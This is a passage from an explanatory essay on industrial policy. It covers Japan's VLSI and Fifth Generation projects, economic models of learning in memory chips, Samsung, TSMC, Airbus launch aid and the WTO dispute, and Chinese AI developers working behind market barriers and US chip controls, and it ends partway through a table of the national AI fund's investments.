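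The American firms they were chasing had also had state help. In 1965 the US military bought 72% of all integrated circuits, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2024). An integrated circuit, or chip, is a set of electronic components etched onto one piece of silicon. Memory chips hold a computer's working data and are named for their capacity, so a 16K chip stores about 16,000 bits. Each generation held four times as much as the one before.

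### Japan's VLSI project

Japan opened its market fully to imported chips in 1974, under American pressure, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Officials at the trade ministry, MITI, feared that IBM would soon build computers around much denser chips than Japanese firms could make. They responded with the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project, which ran from 1976 to 1980 and brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba.

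MITI left these five firms as competitors, whereas Britain had merged its computer makers into ICL. It divided the research by how close it was to a product. A joint laboratory, with about 100 researchers from the firms and a state institute, worked on problems they all shared, such as drawing finer lines on silicon and growing purer crystals. Three of its six sections built rival machines for drawing the lines. Two smaller groups, one of Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other of NEC and Toshiba, worked on actual chips. METI, MITI's successor, therefore counts seven member companies, the five firms and two joint ventures. Each firm then designed, made and sold its own chips.

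The project cost about 70 billion yen over four years, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*. The museum's timeline gives a total of 110 billion. The government's 29 billion was roughly $115 million at the exchange rates of the time, or about a third of what France spent on its computer industry between 1966 and 1975. That share excludes research by NTT, the state telephone company, which had its own large chip programme.

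According to the National Academies in Washington, the project's main technical goal was to draw circuits with electron beams. Chipmakers kept using light for mass production and came to use electron beams mainly to make masks, the stencils that the light shines through. But the project had also ordered optical machines from the camera maker Nikon, which became the world's leading supplier of them in the 1980s.

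The Computer History Museum's *1978* credits MITI's VLSI project with putting Japan ahead in 64K and larger memory chips. NTT deserves some of that credit, since it passed its own 64K and 256K designs to Japanese manufacturers at little cost. SEMATECH, the research consortium that American firms set up with federal money in 1987, took the VLSI project as its model, according to *Competition and Cooperation* (2015).

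### The Fifth Generation project

MITI's next big computing project, the Fifth Generation Computer project, went much worse. It ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate), nearly all of it public money. It aimed to build a computer that could reason about what it knew and converse in ordinary language. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, committed the project to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. His researchers designed special machines to run such programs on many processors at once.

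The machines worked, and the largest had several hundred processors, but hardly anyone wanted to buy one. Ordinary computers had become so much faster and cheaper that they could run logic programs well enough, and AI researchers were losing interest in hand-written rules. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone.

The VLSI project had also backed a technique that lost, so picking the wrong one can't be the whole explanation. Part of the difference was that the VLSI project had a clearer target. Baldwin and Krugman (1986) point out in *Market Access and International Competition* that in the late 1970s everyone in the industry knew a 64K memory chip was possible and roughly how to make it. Customers were already buying 16K chips and would plainly want the next size up. Nobody knew whether logic programming would lead to a reasoning machine, or who would pay for one. The VLSI firms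 also put up more than half of the money and had other ways to use what they learnt, while Fuchi's institute relied on a single approach and a single funder.

### What if Japan's home market had been open?

The VLSI subsidy was modest, and American chipmakers complained at least as much about access to Japanese customers. Baldwin and Krugman estimated that American companies supplied 88% of the memory chips sold in the United States and 72% of those sold in third countries, but only about 13% of those sold in Japan. Shipping costs were too low to explain the gap. The Americans alleged that the big Japanese electronics companies, which both made and bought chips, were buying from one another with the government's tacit encouragement.

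Baldwin and Krugman built a simulation to find out how much this mattered for the 16K chip, the first that Japan exported in large numbers. Their model starts from how factories learn. When a plant begins making a new chip, as many as 95% of the chips may not work. Engineers then adjust temperatures, timings and chemicals, and the share of good chips rises with every batch. In the model a firm chooses its capacity, K, when a generation begins and keeps it until the end. After a time t,

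good chips per batch = (K × t)^θ

output = K^(1+θ) × t^θ

With θ set at 0.39, a firm that doubles its capacity produces about 2.6 times as many good chips. A firm with assured sales at home can therefore build a bigger plant, learn faster and charge less abroad.

The model of the 1978 to 1983 market assumes six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones, all earning zero profit. It derives costs from prices and sales, and puts American firms' costs about 6% below those of Japanese firms of the same size. To explain why the Americans sold so little in Japan, the model must include the equivalent of a 26% tariff.

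When Baldwin and Krugman removed that tariff from their simulation, the Japanese firms disappeared. Fewer sales at home raised their costs, which lost them more sales and raised their costs again, until none found it worth entering the market. A seventh American firm met some of the demand, and the price in Japan fell from $1.47 to $1.37. In a second experiment, each country blocked the other's chips, and the Japanese price rose to $2.19.

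In the model, the closed market made Japan an exporter but also left it worse off, because Japanese buyers paid about 7% more than they would have under free trade and Japanese producers made no profit to offset this. But the welfare result follows almost automatically from the assumption of zero profit. The model also covers only one generation of chip. It leaves out any help that making 16K chips gave Japanese firms in 64K chips, which they went on to dominate, and any benefits to other Japanese industries.

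Under standard assumptions about competition, the strong learning effects in Baldwin and Krugman's model would have left room for only about two profitable firms. To keep nine in business, they had to assume that firms competed much less fiercely than is normal in such models. They conceded that their results would be much less striking if they had overstated the advantage of size.

### How much chipmakers learn from one another

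Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested several of these assumptions on quarterly sales by 32 firms, covering seven generations of memory chip from 1974 to 1992. Firms don't publish their production costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed that a firm's costs depend on its accumulated experience:

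experience = own output + a × output of other domestic firms + b × output of foreign firms

If a and b are zero, firms learn only from their own production. If both are one, a firm learns as much from each chip a rival makes as from each chip it makes itself.

Costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled. The estimates of a and b averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a chip made by another firm, at home or abroad, added roughly a third as much to a firm's experience as one it made itself. Japanese firms learnt no faster than others and didn't start from lower costs. Some learning rates changed sharply when Irwin and Klenow allowed for costs that fall with time regardless of experience. The rate for the 1M chip dropped from 18% to about 1%, while the rate for the 4M chip rose from 19% to 32%.

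Irwin and Klenow also criticise the widely quoted figure of 28% per doubling, which Baldwin and Krugman had borrowed, because it rests on old industry averages. This does little to weaken the simulation, since the 1986 paper uses 0.28 as an exponent, which makes costs fall by only about 18% per doubling. Irwin and Klenow's own estimates for the standard 16K chip are higher, at 20 to 29%.

Spillovers are a more serious problem for the claim that the Japanese firms would all have vanished. The simulated Japanese firm sells about 70% of its chips at home. If it lost all of those sales to American firms and learned only from its own output, as in the simulation, its costs would rise by about 39%. If it also learned from rivals' output, with each of their chips counting for 0.3 of one of its own, its costs would rise by about 5%. That increase could still have been fatal to firms already at a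 disadvantage, but their disappearance looks much less certain.

Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chip helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. Seven firms new to memory chips began making the 64K chip, while five older producers dropped out. This is discouraging for a government trying to capture an industry, because a lead bought with subsidies may last only the three to five years of a product's life. But it helps followers, because the leaders' accumulated experience loses much of its value with each new generation, so a newcomer doesn't have to make up for all the years it missed.

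More recent evidence from contract chipmaking is similar. Goldberg and colleagues studied 17,089 survey responses on chips made between 2004 and 2019, and estimate that costs fell by about 22% with each doubling of cumulative output, with strong spillovers between countries. They infer the spillovers partly from the low prices at which late entrants start selling, but say they can't rule out that those prices instead reflect subsidies during the first months of production.

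### Samsung's entry into memory chips

South Korea's government named semiconductors a strategic product in its plan for 1977 to 1981, when income per head was $459, about the same as Guatemala's. According to Goldberg and colleagues, it provided an industrial estate for chip and computer production, a protected home market, and a public research institute, now called ETRI, that worked with the big family-controlled conglomerates. Through the 1980s the government also paid for the vast majority of South Korea's semiconductor research.

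South Korean chipmakers got most of their designs from the United States. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, and each bought a company based in the United States for its engineers. Samsung licensed its 64K memory chip from Micron, then a small firm in Idaho. Japanese firms shared much less because they expected to compete with the Korean firms.

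Samsung began selling the 64K chip in 1984. Other firms had been selling it since 1978, and the average price had fallen from $150 to $3.16. In 1985 memory prices collapsed, in some cases to a tenth of what they had been a year earlier. Samsung lost heavily on memory chips for several years, but its founder, Lee Byung-chul, kept building factories and paid for them partly with money from the group's other businesses.

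Protection at home was little use to Samsung in this period because South Korea had few computer makers. Samsung had to sell most of its memory chips abroad, mainly to American companies that could buy the same chips from a Japanese supplier. Its managers learned from every order how their costs and defect rates compared with the best in the world. ICL's managers had no such regular test, because their largest customer was their own government. The economist Alice Amsden argued in 1989 that South Korea gave firms across its economy cheap credit and protection on condition that they exported.

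Samsung also benefited from American pressure on Japan. In 1986 the United States pushed Japan into an agreement that led Japanese firms to cut production. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the agreement affected the 64K and 256K chips like a 25% increase in Japanese firms' costs. Prices recovered just as Samsung's new factories were increasing production. By 1992 Samsung had the first working 64M chip, and it soon became the world's largest maker of memory.

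Korean firms could tell from their export customers how competitive they were, but losses did not always put the weaker ones out of business. In 1999 the government pushed Goldstar's successor, LG, into selling its chip business to Hyundai's, and the combined firm, later called Hynix, nearly collapsed in 2001. Its creditors, several of them banks under state control, rescued it more than once, and the United States and the European Union put extra duties on its chips because they considered the rescue a subsidy. The firm, now SK Hynix, survived to become the leading supplier of the fast memory that AI chips need, contrary to what Kornai's account of the soft budget constraint would suggest.

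Japan tried something similar, less successfully. Its remaining memory businesses had mostly merged into one company, Elpida, which took 30 billion yen from a state-owned bank in 2009 and went bankrupt in 2012. Micron then bought it. Japanese firms had reached the frontier in memory within a few years of the VLSI project but later fell behind.

### TSMC's public capital and foreign customers

Taiwan had no conglomerates as large as South Korea's, so its government took on more of the risk. In the mid-1970s it set up a public electronics laboratory with a pilot factory and obtained the technology from RCA, an American electronics company. Goldberg and colleagues describe how the laboratory moved towards denser chips and passed what it had learnt to private firms through licences and spin-off companies. Firms that entered the industry also got cheap loans, tax breaks and low-cost land.

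TSMC was the most ambitious of the spin-offs. Its founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before Taiwan recruited him to run its industrial research institute. He proposed a company that would make only chips designed by other firms, at a time when most chip companies designed and made their own. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest. A government fund put in 48.3% of the capital, and the Dutch company Philips took 27.5% and supplied technology licences. Officials pressed Taiwanese business families to provide the rest.

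TSMC began about two generations behind the leaders, and Taiwan had too few chip designers to fill its factory, so it had to persuade American firms to hand over their designs and rely on it for delivery. Intel tried TSMC in 1988, but first sent engineers to inspect the plant, and they gave the company a long list of faults to correct. A new customer like this pushes a supplier to improve, because it has no reason to overlook faults to please the supplier or a ministry.

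TSMC's model also suited a late entrant, because it could fill expensive factories by pooling orders from many designers, without winning customers for its own chips. Designers no longer needed about $2 billion for a plant, so their numbers soon grew greatly. As TSMC grew, the government sold most of its stake and now holds about 6%.

### Would they have succeeded without help?

Japan is the best case for thinking that chipmakers could have succeeded without state support. NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi were large companies with their own computer businesses, and could have paid for the VLSI research themselves, though it might have gone more slowly. Their cost disadvantage in 16K chips was small, and Japanese buyers might have preferred Japanese chips whatever the government did. Baldwin and Krugman say they can't tell how far the government, rather than the structure of Japanese business, kept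 foreign chips out.

But state help in Japan started long before 1976. From the 1950s, MITI decided which firms could license foreign chip technology and guaranteed payment to the foreign owners. According to Goldberg and colleagues, it forced changes in the Japanese firm's favour in 40% of the agreements submitted to it. A firm negotiating alone, with few contacts and no reputation abroad, would probably have paid more or been refused. By the late 1970s, the Japanese companies that seemed able to manage without state help had already received it for about twenty years.

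Samsung is harder to judge. Its owners took the large risks and covered the losses, and Goldstar and Hyundai had much the same public support without doing as well. That suggests management mattered a great deal. On the other hand, the state had been training engineers and paying for research for years before Samsung made its first 64K chip. (South Korea's present AI programme also supports several rival firms.)

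The objection is weakest for TSMC. Most private investors who had the chance to fund it declined. Chip designers wanted contract manufacturing, so somebody would probably have tried it eventually, but there is little reason to think the first big company to do so would have been Taiwanese.

State support has not always been enough. China has backed its chip industry for decades, often with the same methods, but Goldberg and colleagues cite figures showing that it had 7% of world chip fabrication, none of it at the frontier. They think access to foreign technology explains much of the difference. They found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies, and American firms were willing to sell them licences. China repeatedly failed to get the partners it wanted for its national champions,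 and until the 2010s its own chip market was too small to give it bargaining power.

It is uncertain how much credit industrial policy deserves. Goldberg and colleagues call government support "vital" in their 2026 abstract, but in a shorter abstract for the National Bureau of Economic Research they say only that it played "an important role". Their history can't show how each industry would have developed without government support. It does show that, besides providing money, public agencies repeatedly found foreign technology, bargained for it and taught local firms to use it. This worked only while the foreign owners were willing to sell.

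## Airbus and public launch aid

France and Britain never produced a computer maker that could keep up with IBM, but over the same years they helped build an aircraft maker that caught up with Boeing. Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium of French and West German manufacturers, and Spanish and British firms joined later. American companies delivered 289 of the 334 large jets that airlines received in 1970, excluding Soviet aircraft.

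### How launch aid worked

An aircraft maker spends heavily for years before it delivers a new model. For each new Airbus model, the partner countries' governments lent part of this cost, in loans known as launch aid. Airbus started repaying only once the aircraft was selling. In the early decades it had to repay only as far as it made a profit, according to *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988). If a model sold badly, the governments bore the loss. The loans were therefore closer to buying shares than to ordinary lending, except that a private investor would have expected a better return for the risk. West Germany also gave its Airbus partner exchange-rate guarantees, as the economist Gernot Klepper notes. These mattered because airlines pay for aircraft in dollars, while the German firm paid its workers in marks.

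The terms became stricter in 1992, when the United States and the European Community agreed to limit aircraft subsidies. According to Irwin and Pavcnik's *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (2001; journal version 2004), governments could cover at most 33% of development costs, and Airbus had to make a repayment on every aircraft it sold. The agreement also banned production subsidies and limited indirect support from military programmes, Europe's main complaint about Boeing.

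Lenders could still lose a lot. The A380, a very large aircraft that Airbus launched around 2000, was supposed to cost about $12 billion to develop, with France, Germany and Britain covering roughly a third. Suppose, with invented terms, that they lent $4 billion without interest and that Airbus promised to repay $8 million on each of the first 500 aircraft. Airbus ended production in 2021 after delivering 251, so the governments would have got back about half. (Airbus had originally said that 250 sales would be enough to break even, but development ended up costing far more than $12 billion.)

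### From four aircraft a year to parity with Boeing

Airbus delivered four of its first model, the A300, in 1974, and only 57 by the end of 1978. One early American customer, Eastern Air Lines, flew four A300s for six months without paying for them before it ordered 23. Sales then picked up. According to Baldwin and Krugman's figures, Airbus's share of all large jet deliveries rose from 1% in 1974 to 6% in 1979 and 18% in 1984.

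The A320, a smaller aircraft for short routes, followed in 1988 and became Airbus's best seller. Airbus was slower to catch up in wide-bodies, the larger aircraft with two aisles. Judging by Irwin and Pavcnik's market shares, it sold only about a quarter of them in 1998. Airbus took 33 years to overtake Boeing in total deliveries, which it first did in 2003, with 305 aircraft to Boeing's 281.

### An industry with room for one or two firms

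Aircraft makers, like chipmakers, become more efficient with practice. Baldwin and Krugman assume that production costs fall by about 13% each time a firm's cumulative output doubles. This learning effect and the development costs leave room for very few makers of any one type of aircraft. In the early 1970s McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed launched similar three-engine jets, the DC-10 and the L-1011. Both lost money, and Lockheed then left the airliner business.

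In the early 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a subsidy can change which firms stay in an industry like this. The table below gives invented profits, in billions of dollars, for a market that can support only one firm.

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | Boeing −1, Airbus −1 | Boeing 10, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 10 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

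If Boeing is already committed, Airbus would lose $1 billion by entering, so it stays out. If European governments promise Airbus $2 billion for building, it makes $1 billion against Boeing and $12 billion alone, so it builds whatever Boeing does. If Boeing hasn't yet committed, it would then lose $1 billion by building, so it stays out. Europe has spent $2 billion to win a $10 billion profit that would otherwise have gone to the United States.

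The result depends heavily on the numbers. If Boeing's costs are a little lower, so that it earns $1 billion even when both firms build, it stays in the market. Europe then pays a $2 billion subsidy, and Airbus makes a profit of only $1 billion with the subsidy included. The United States could also subsidise Boeing. Both firms would then build, and taxpayers on both sides would lose. A government would have to know the rival firm's costs quite accurately to be sure which of these situations it was in.

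Europe was in the less favourable game with the A300. Boeing went ahead with a competing aircraft, the 767, and began delivering it in 1982. A300 deliveries fell from 46 in 1982 to 21 in 1983.

### Who gained from the A300

Baldwin and Krugman tried to work out what the subsidy for the A300 had achieved. In their model, two firms each pay $1.5 billion to develop an aircraft and choose how many to build each year until 1998, and their production costs fall with experience. To make the model match the price, total sales and Airbus's market share in 1984, they had to set Airbus's production costs 17% above Boeing's for the same number of aircraft. The simulated A300 loses money even if Airbus's owners require no return, so it wouldn't have existed without public money.

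They then ran the model without Airbus, which left Boeing as the only seller and raised the price of an aircraft in 1984 from $50 million to $69 million. The table shows how much each region gained or lost from the subsidy, in billions of 1974 dollars discounted at 5%.

| Region | Gain to aircraft buyers | Loss to taxpayers or Boeing | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | 1.47 (subsidy) | −0.04 |
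| United States | 2.30 | 5.28 (Boeing's profits) | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | 1.81 | none | +1.81 |

On these figures Europe roughly broke even. Airbus made no profit, so Europe's gains came from cheaper aircraft. The world as a whole lost about $1.2 billion, partly because two firms each paid to develop much the same aircraft.

The European result could easily have gone either way. When Baldwin and Krugman assumed that airlines cared less about price, the subsidy cost only $0.3 billion and European buyers gained nearly $2 billion. When they assumed that airlines cared more, the subsidy cost about $2 billion and buyers gained half of that. In another version, airlines that would have bought A300s before 1982 didn't wait for the 767, and Europe came out about $1 billion ahead. (Baldwin and Krugman report an American loss of about $0.5 billion for this version, although their own table implies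 a gain of $0.8 billion.)

One of the model's forecasts was fairly accurate. It predicted that Airbus would sell 398 A300s between 1979 and 1998, and the actual figure was about 424, based on Irwin and Pavcnik's total for the whole period since 1974.

The assumption that Boeing would otherwise have had a monopoly is less certain. Catherine Mann, an economist then at the World Bank, pointed out in a published comment that McDonnell Douglas might have entered instead. In that case aircraft would have been cheaper even without Airbus, so the subsidy would have helped buyers less and hurt Boeing less. Another commentator, Richard Harris, objected to treating Boeing as unsubsidised when it had large, secure defence contracts.

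Mann also argued that aircraft makers carry what they learn from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found little such carryover in memory chips, but Airbus probably couldn't have built the A320 without its experience with the A300. Baldwin and Krugman counted only the A300, so they left out what may have been the subsidy's largest benefit. If even part of the A320's later profits counts as a benefit of the subsidy, the programme as a whole may well pass Bastable's test, though Baldwin and Krugman's study can't establish that.

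### What the 1992 limits did to prices

When Airbus repaid only out of profits, it could win an order with a deep discount and delay repaying the governments. Irwin and Pavcnik cite Alan Boyd, a former Airbus chairman, who admitted that the company had set low prices because it needed to "get our feet in the door". Requiring a repayment on every aircraft makes such discounts more expensive.

Irwin and Pavcnik studied aircraft prices from 1985 to 1998. Allowing for economic growth, oil prices, market concentration and a general upward trend, they found that prices were about 3.7% higher after the 1992 agreement. The rise was similar for Airbus and Boeing, and about what one would expect from a 5% increase in the cost of building each aircraft. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and something else that changed around 1992 could explain the rise. But it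 fits Baldwin and Krugman's finding that airlines everywhere had benefited from European subsidies.

Their forecast for the A380 shows how hard it was for a lender to judge a project, even with good data. They expected Airbus to sell 38 a year at a 20% discount, or 760 over twenty years, three times as many as it sold. They also expected the A380 to take more sales from Airbus's own A330 and A340 than from the Boeing 747.

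### The trade dispute

The United States challenged the European subsidies at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in October 2004, and the European side filed its own case against American support for Boeing. To win, the United States had to show that launch aid had harmed its interests, which in practice meant showing that the aid had worked. USTR's *Executive Summary of the First Submission of the United States of America* (2006) credits four governments with taking Airbus from nothing to the world's largest producer.

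In May 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that launch aid for models from the A300 to the A380 had caused "serious prejudice" to American interests, according to beSpacific, a legal news site. In 2018 it found that the EU had still not fully complied over wide-bodies and very large aircraft, the British trade association ADS reported. The WTO also ruled against the United States, but by 2019 the only American measure still in breach was a Washington state tax break worth about $100 million a year, according to an American statement that Third World Network reproduced. The EU had wanted many more American measures found in breach.

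Both sides then won permission to retaliate, the United States against $7.5 billion of trade and the EU against $4 billion. The tariffs were 15% on aircraft and 25% on other goods, including French wine, European cheese, and American tractors and nuts. Importers paid $2.2 billion in duties in the United States and $1.1 billion in the EU, according to EUbusiness. As in Brazil's computer dispute, much of the burden fell on industries that had nothing to do with the subsidies.

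In June 2021 the two sides suspended these tariffs for five years and agreed that future financing should be on market terms. The United States kept the right to reimpose its tariffs if European support crossed "a red line", according to the White House's *On the record press call by United States Trade Representative* (2021). The agreement came under strain in 2026. In June the European Investment Bank announced a €3 billion loan to Airbus for research and development, and in October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that he had received no details of it. The EU rejected his complaint and said it remained committed to the 2021 deal (Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026)).

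Airbus has plainly met Mill's requirement that a supported industry be able to learn to compete. It delivered more aircraft than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025. Whether the help has also ended, as Mill required, depends on the terms of loans like this one, because borrowing from a public bank at a market rate isn't much of a subsidy.

### Why launch aid could work for aircraft

Airbus had longer to find customers than chip or computer makers did, because a successful airliner sells for about twenty years. A generation of memory chips lasted three to five years, and ICL's new range of mainframes was out of date almost as soon as it went on sale. Airbus could spend five years finding customers for the A300 and still have most of the plane's sales ahead of it. The A300 also had no close competitor until the 767. It was smaller than the American wide-bodies and cheaper to run than the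 older single-aisle jets.

Most of Airbus's customers were outside Europe. Baldwin and Krugman put Europe's share of demand at about 26% in the early 1980s, and *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that even now only about a third of Airbus's revenue comes from Europe. An American airline choosing dozens of aircraft compared fuel, maintenance and reliability, and had no reason to favour Airbus because European governments backed it. This discipline was weaker than the discipline Samsung faced, though, because an order won with a subsidised discount is weaker evidence of an aircraft's quality than an order at full price.

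Sharing the cost among several governments made the losses bearable, and some people now propose a jointly owned frontier AI developer along the same lines. But each government that funded Airbus wanted factories in its own country, so Airbus made the wings in Britain and much of the fuselage in Germany, and assembled the aircraft in France. Splitting production this way may explain part of the 17% cost disadvantage in Baldwin and Krugman's model.

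Concorde had shared funding too, but it failed commercially. France and Britain agreed in 1962 to develop the supersonic airliner, which flew passengers at twice the speed of sound, something no American airliner has done. But it burned a lot of fuel, carried only about 100 people and was too loud to fly at full speed over most land. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy it in 1973, and only Air France and British Airways, both state-owned, flew it, with 14 aircraft between them. The British government had wanted to cancel the project as early as 1964, but the treaty had no exit clause, and ministers feared that France would sue for damages.

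## Chinese AI developers in a closed home market

China has shut the leading American AI models out of its market, and its best developers are still only months behind them. Brazil's computer makers had similar protection but trailed by years. The Chinese state also invests in its AI developers, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had built the models that made them famous before the state bought any of their shares.

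### Registration and blocked websites

China's internet filters block the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a model to the Chinese public must register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests the model must pass. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political. It must also answer at least 95% of a set of permitted questions, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

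The regulator had registered 748 services by the end of 2025, none of them a leading American model. Firms that build public products on another company's model must choose a registered one, so foreign companies turn to Chinese suppliers. A senior official at the regulator told the Financial Times in 2024 that Apple would face a long and difficult process if it tried to launch its own AI features in China without a local partner, and Apple chose Alibaba as its partner.

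American developers also keep themselves out of the Chinese market. OpenAI cut off programmers in China in July 2024, and Anthropic extended its ban in September 2025 to companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. Even if Beijing dropped its filters, Chinese developers would still have most of their home market to themselves.

The barrier does not keep out all foreign models. Chinese programmers reach American models through virtual private networks and resellers, much as Brazilians bought smuggled computers. Anyone can also download a foreign open-weight model, so Chinese developers have been able to study and modify Meta's Llama models since 2023.

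### Baidu after Google

Baidu has had this sort of protection the longest. Google ran a censored search engine in China until 2010, when it accused hackers there of breaking into its systems and decided to stop filtering results. That March it redirected mainland users to its Hong Kong site, which the authorities later blocked. The research firm Analysys International estimated that Google had about 36% of the Chinese search market at the end of 2009 and Baidu had 58%. A year later Baidu had about 75%.

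Baidu dominated search for a decade, but its service had serious faults. In 2016 a student named Wei Zexi died after paying for an ineffective cancer treatment he had found through a paid result on Baidu. Regulators then made the company limit its medical advertising.

Baidu began spending some of its profits on AI early. In 2017, researchers at its California laboratory showed that a model's errors fall predictably as its training data grows, about two years before OpenAI published its better-known work on the subject. In March 2023, Baidu became the first large Chinese company to present an answer to ChatGPT, but it showed a recorded demonstration and its shares fell. A protected market, money and ideas were not enough to put Baidu among the Chinese developers nearest the frontier today. Possible reasons include the lack of a strong competitor in search, the years it spent on self-driving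 cars, and bad decisions, but one company's history is not enough evidence to separate their effects.

### What the chip controls do

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China have directly hurt Chinese AI developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the ban. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The US government barred sales of the H800 to China as well in October 2023.

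The same controls protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition, much as an import ban would. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 44 times as much as a year earlier. Two of its domestic rivals, Moore Threads and MetaX, went public that December.

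Beijing has also discouraged the use of foreign chips. In September 2025, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times, and several provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips. When President Trump agreed that December to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, it was unclear whether Chinese officials still wanted the chips.

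Protecting the chipmakers puts the AI developers at a disadvantage, as happened to Brazil's computer makers when they had to buy expensive local parts. DeepSeek tried to train a successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from officials, but had so many technical failures that it went back to Nvidia's chips for training, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. The protection may eventually succeed if assured sales let Chinese chipmakers learn as quickly as the simulated Japanese firms did in Baldwin and Krugman's model. But Huawei and the others also lack access to the most advanced manufacturing equipment, which more customers won't give them.

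The shortage of chips has probably pushed developers towards more efficient designs. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. When working on very long documents, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs only 27% of the computation per word fragment and 10% of the working memory that its predecessor needed. These are DeepSeek's own figures, reported in Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). DeepSeek publishes its methods, though, so rivals with more chips can make the same savings and keep most of their advantage.

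### The national team of 2017

In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named four companies to what the press called the national AI team. It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. The ministry added SenseTime, which specialised in computer vision, in 2018, and ten more companies in 2019. Membership seems to have brought prestige and a role in public projects more than large grants.

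The table compares that list with the Chinese developers now nearest the frontier.

| Developer | On the ministry's list? | Main money before the state invested | First known state investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes, 2017 | Foreign venture capital, then online shopping | China's sovereign wealth fund, 2012 |
| Xiaomi | Yes, 2019, for smart homes | Venture capital and phone sales | China Mobile, at its 2018 share listing |
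| Zhipu | No, founded 2019 | Venture capital; staff and technology from Tsinghua, a public university | A social security fund vehicle, by 2023 |
| DeepSeek | No, founded 2023 | High-Flyer's trading profits | National AI fund, June 2026 |
| Moonshot | No, founded 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent and venture funds | Beijing and Shanghai funds and China Mobile, May 2026 |

Only Alibaba was on the original list. The ministry picked it to manage traffic, and choosing it took no special insight because it was already one of the largest technology companies in China. Xiaomi joined the list for its connected household appliances and funds its models from its phone and appliance business.

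This test is a little unfair to the ministry, because it could not have named firms that did not yet exist. State venture investors had more opportunities. The internet regulator and the finance ministry set up the China Internet Investment Fund in 2017. It holds shares in at least 36 AI companies, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a republished tally of three state funds. Six of those companies develop large models, but none of the six is near the frontier. The best known are ModelBest and Unisound, a speech company that the fund backed in 2018.

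The fund has done well as a financial investor. Thirty-six of its 100 companies have listed their shares, and it backed the robot maker Unitree as early as 2022. But its portfolio offers no evidence that Chinese officials were good at picking the firms that would lead in large models, though some of the six model developers may never have aimed at the frontier.

Moonshot is the clearest case of state investors arriving after a developer had neared the frontier. iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and venture firms such as HongShan and ZhenFund backed it first. In early 2026, its Kimi K2.5 model came close to the leading American models on published tests. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reports that state funds from Beijing and Shanghai and the state-owned telephone company China Mobile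 became shareholders in May. Moonshot's valuation had risen from $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $20 billion by then, so the state paid more than four times as much per share as it would have five months earlier.

CNA's *DeepSeek's outside funding draws interest from Alibaba, Chinese state funds* reported that state funds were interested by February 2025, soon after R1 made the company famous. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, took no outside money for another sixteen months. Because the delay was partly his choice, it is weak evidence about the state's judgement. The delay also meant that DeepSeek built V3, R1 and V4 without state shareholders.

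Zhipu is the exception. It grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University. The city governments of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into it in early 2025, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It trails Moonshot by a wide margin on the current Intelligence Index.

### What the national AI fund bought

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund dates from January 2025 and has about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $9 billion at late-2026 exchange rates. The Ministry of Industry and the finance ministry set it up days after Washington tightened its chip controls, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The fund has never published a list of its investments. On 19 October 2026 an official said it had backed a batch of high-quality projects, but did not name them.

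Company registrations and press reports fill in some of this. Sina's tally has about 16 deals, including these six.

| Company | Product | The fund's investment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Large models | 0.28%, about 980 million yuan |
| Moonshot | Large models | Co-led a $3.5 billion round; amount unpublished |
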